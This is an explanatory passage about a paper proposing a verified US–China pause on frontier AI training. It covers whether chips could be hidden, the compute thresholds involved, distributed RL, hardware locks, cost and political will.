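The most obvious objection is that countries or companies could hide the chips they already own. Anthropic remarked in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. This is plainly true of small runs, and Mint concedes that nobody may be able to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But Mint argues that large runs are harder to hide. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and Mint estimates that going well beyond such models would take hundreds of thousands. The owner would have to disguise what all those chips were doing for months.

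Chips are also expensive, and companies leave records when they buy them or claim tax relief on them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who also co-wrote the paper, wrote that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. His *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) adds that inference-only chips would be no use for advancing the frontier even if someone stole or smuggled them. If the world had 20 million training-capable chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. That is less than a fifth of what Astra needed by Fithian's estimate, but nearly twice as many as Reflection AI used for Beam's RL. Hidden chips would therefore be more dangerous if someone used them to improve an existing model than if they tried to pre-train a new one.

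Better training methods would weaken the argument from scale. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. At Gundlach's much slower rate of 1.6-fold a year, it would take only about 900 after ten years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause. The paper accepts that cheating could become easier to hide, and says that how long a pause could last depends partly on the rate of progress.

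*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. It points out that compute would keep growing even if both countries complied, so a secret project could reach the paused frontier in less time each year. If a country's compute doubled annually, a project that would take two years at the start would take one year after the first doubling and six months after the second. A hardwired pause would largely prevent this, since most new chips could not train a model.

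RL spread over many sites is a harder problem. Rollouts can run far from the chips that compute the updates, so a company that cheated might use permitted inference chips for the rollouts and hide only the chips that compute the updates. With the split that Reflection AI used, it would have to hide about a fifth of the 10,500 chips in Beam's RL run, or roughly 2,000. The best protection is the lock that restricts chips to approved models, because every update produces a slightly different model, which a locked chip would not run. A chip that was merely bad at training would not give this protection, and neither would a lock that ignored adapters. Until inference-only chips replaced the old ones, inspectors would have to rely on less certain checks of power, traffic and samples. Fithian acknowledges that these tools are still in development.

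Critics also object to the cost. The paper replies that people would keep the economic benefits of existing models, and that the plan is meant to slow AI progress. It also acknowledges that the developers of the approved models could become privileged monopolists, with no new competitors, unless governments regulated them.

Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he told Nautilus that more AI-related cyberattacks could quickly change what governments consider reasonable. The paper compares the agreement to a repeated game, in which a country that cheats may gain now but lose more later when cooperation ends. That prospect deters cheating only if the other countries are likely to find out. The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has stopped. Holliday suggests the United States could pause alone for a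 while to encourage China to join, but the full ten-year pause would need both countries.
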